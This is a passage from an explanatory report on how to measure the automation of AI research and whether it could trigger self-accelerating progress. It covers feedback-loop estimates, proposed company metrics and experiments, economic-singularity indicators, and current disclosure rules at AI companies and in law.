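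For example, suppose that each year efficiency triples while staff double, experiment compute triples and research inference grows tenfold. If staff, experiment compute and inference take 40, 50 and 10 per cent of spending, effort grows 2.9-fold and r is about 1.04. If they take 20, 40 and 40 per cent, effort grows 4.5-fold and r is about 0.73.

Better AI also adds more to research effort when inference has a larger share of spending. If one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is equivalent to 20 per cent more AI labour, the loop's strength is about 0.14 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. The loop is stronger in the second case even though r is lower, so publishing r without the spending shares could mislead people.

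Companies could also report total R&D spending, adjusted for price changes. The price of compute falls quickly while wages don't, so no standard price index fits AI research and each company would have to construct its own. Cunningham and colleagues also want staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior staff.

They ask for algorithmic efficiency at several scales because an algorithm that helps a large training run may do little for a small one. A company could train models with last year's methods and this year's at four or five sizes and compare the compute each needs. Repeating the comparison every year at one fixed size would give the figure most comparable to the doubling times in the table. That figure would still somewhat overstate the researchers' contribution if they had more chips for experiments each year.

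Training and inference efficiency need separate measurements. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model with a second loop, in which better AI finds cheaper ways to run AI and the extra AI labour then improves training. The two loops together could pass the threshold even if neither does alone. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is weak at present, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT test gained little from extra spending.

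Research output per ECI point is the hardest quantity to measure. Existing trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, but the loop depends on how much more researchers produce with a slightly better model. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of extra capability. If the models were one point apart, the trial would have to detect a gain of around 15 per cent, the threshold in their calibration, which is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's developer trials. Models five points apart would make it easier to tell whether the threshold is met, because output would double at 15 per cent per point but rise by only 54 per cent at 9 per cent per point. But the company would have to make some of its teams use an outdated model for months, and the result would be an average over the five points.

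The last request is for AI's share of technical advances. If people produce as many efficiency gains as before, progress is twice as fast when AI produces half of all gains and five times as fast when it produces 80 per cent. The speedup is smaller if AI made discoveries that people would otherwise have made. Companies would also have to decide who gets credit when a person has the idea and an agent makes it work, and weight advances by size, because agents tend to find the easy ones first.

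Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, many of them concerned with human oversight. Six bear directly on the pace of research:

| Measure | Possible sign of automation | What else could cause it | How feasible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed test score | Large, sustained falls | Better data or larger training runs | Moderate to high |
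| Staff surveys | Larger reported gains | Enthusiasm for new tools | High |
| Researchers' time | Less coding, more directing and checking of AI | New company priorities | Moderate |
| Number and performance of researchers | Fewer people, or wider gaps between them | Funding or the job market | Moderate to high |
| Uses of compute | More inference inside the company | Changes in customer demand | Moderate to high |
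| Compute's share of R&D spending | A rising share | Larger training runs or changes in chip prices | High |

These measures work best together. A rising compute share could just mean a bigger training run, but a breakdown of the company's compute use would show whether the money went to AI labour. Comparing inference for research with inference for customers would help separate automation from ordinary growth. Staff numbers could be misleading because people become more valuable while they do the tasks that hold up the rest of the work, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before AI can replace its researchers.

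The most serious weakness of the measures is that most of them record automation only after it has happened. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automating the last task people still do, such as setting the direction of research, could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the measures.

### Experiments on labour and compute

It's hard to tell from published data what would happen if labour multiplied while compute stayed fixed, because companies have always expanded both. The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues call this expensive. At the earlier figures of $1,200 a day for a researcher and $1,700 for the researcher's experiments, a team of five costs about $1.8 million for six months. A trial with ten ordinary teams, ten with twice the people, ten with twice the compute and ten with twice both would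 cost around $110 million. The teams could do useful research during the trial, so the company wouldn't lose all of that money.

Even this trial might not reveal the elasticity of substitution, σ, because doubling labour is too small a change. If a laboratory spends equally on labour and compute, doubling its labour raises research effort by 46 per cent when σ is 2, 41 per cent when σ is 1 and 33 per cent when σ is 0.5. Differences between teams would easily hide such small gaps. The gaps become wide only with roughly a hundred times the labour.

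Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in the experiment as a cheaper substitute for people. A company could run a hundred times as many AI agents on a project, though it could not assign a hundred times as many people. In METR's NanoGPT test, inference accounted for perhaps $1,000 to $3,000 of the $10,000 cost of a run, so a hundred times as much inference would cost $100,000 to $300,000. The agents might stall because they run out of ideas rather than because they lack chips, so researchers would also have to give some groups more compute to see whether they start making progress again.

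The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The first two answers would show which input managers consider scarcer, and the third would give an estimate of λ. But estimating σ would require answers accurate to within a few percentage points. The survey in which technical workers gave inconsistent estimates of their own productivity suggests that managers couldn't be that accurate.

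Ho and Whitfill also propose randomising researchers' compute budgets and running two other kinds of experiment. One would test how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. If they usually work well at large scale, limited compute is less of an obstacle. Only a few companies could complete this test, because it requires frontier-scale training runs.

The other measurement is how much progress comes from better data. Researchers could compare models trained with each combination of old or new algorithms and old or new data. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if data explained most of the improvement. The kind of data matters too. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, whereas AI systems might keep designing better tasks for later stages of training.

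One reader of Ho and Whitfill's article on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. They would rather study what stops AI from doing the necessary tasks, such as its need for many examples and its inability to keep learning on the job. That work would help predict when AI could take over research, but not whether progress would then accelerate. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the question either, because the results still have to go into a model that may be wrong.

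### Signs in the wider economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs that a much larger change was coming, in which machines would make economic growth accelerate without limit. If it were coming, productivity growth should keep rising, capital should grow faster than output, and information technology should make up more of that capital. Owners of capital should also receive a growing share of income, eventually approaching all of it. According to an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, Nordhaus found that productivity growth was slowing instead, and concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

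That conclusion predates today's AI systems, but researchers can repeat the tests. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates indicators based on those tests each month, and reported "no decisive evidence of transformation" in July 2026. The lab cautions that its indicators could rise even if no explosion is coming.

A one-time fall in research costs should lift productivity growth for some years, while a self-sustaining acceleration that reached the whole economy should keep raising it. But estimates of current growth differ. Fortune (2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity grew 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article republished by The Nightly, puts the figure at about 1.9 per cent, slightly below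 the long-run average. Brynjolfsson wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend.

These tests are useful for checking claims that AI is already transforming the economy, but they would give little warning of an explosion inside a laboratory, which could begin long before other companies changed how they work.

### What companies publish and what laws require

Companies already publish some of the easier measures, including the records of productivity and AI use described earlier. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also lists Anthropic's figures on people's ability to oversee agents, and OpenAI's on the speed of experiments, how often agents succeed and how often people have to step in. Neither company has proposed a level of these measures at which it would limit automation.

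Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for what their models can do. As Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe them, Anthropic's policy refers to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and OpenAI's "High" level refers to a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant. A large one-time saving could lead to either threshold being crossed as easily as a self-sustaining loop could, so crossing one would not show which is happening.

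California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and the EU AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute for the systems it covers. Neither requirement would reveal how a company divides its research spending or what share of advances its AI produces. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either cover AI research inside companies inadequately or don't specify which indicators to report. They suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports to officials and outside auditors.

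Some of the most useful figures are also the most commercially sensitive. A breakdown of compute would show rivals how many chips a company has and where it expects progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect these figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. These totals could show whether AI labour is taking a growing share of research spending, but they would hide a single company that had pulled ahead. Companies might also understate how much they have automated if they feared that governments would intervene, so outside auditors would need access to the underlying records.
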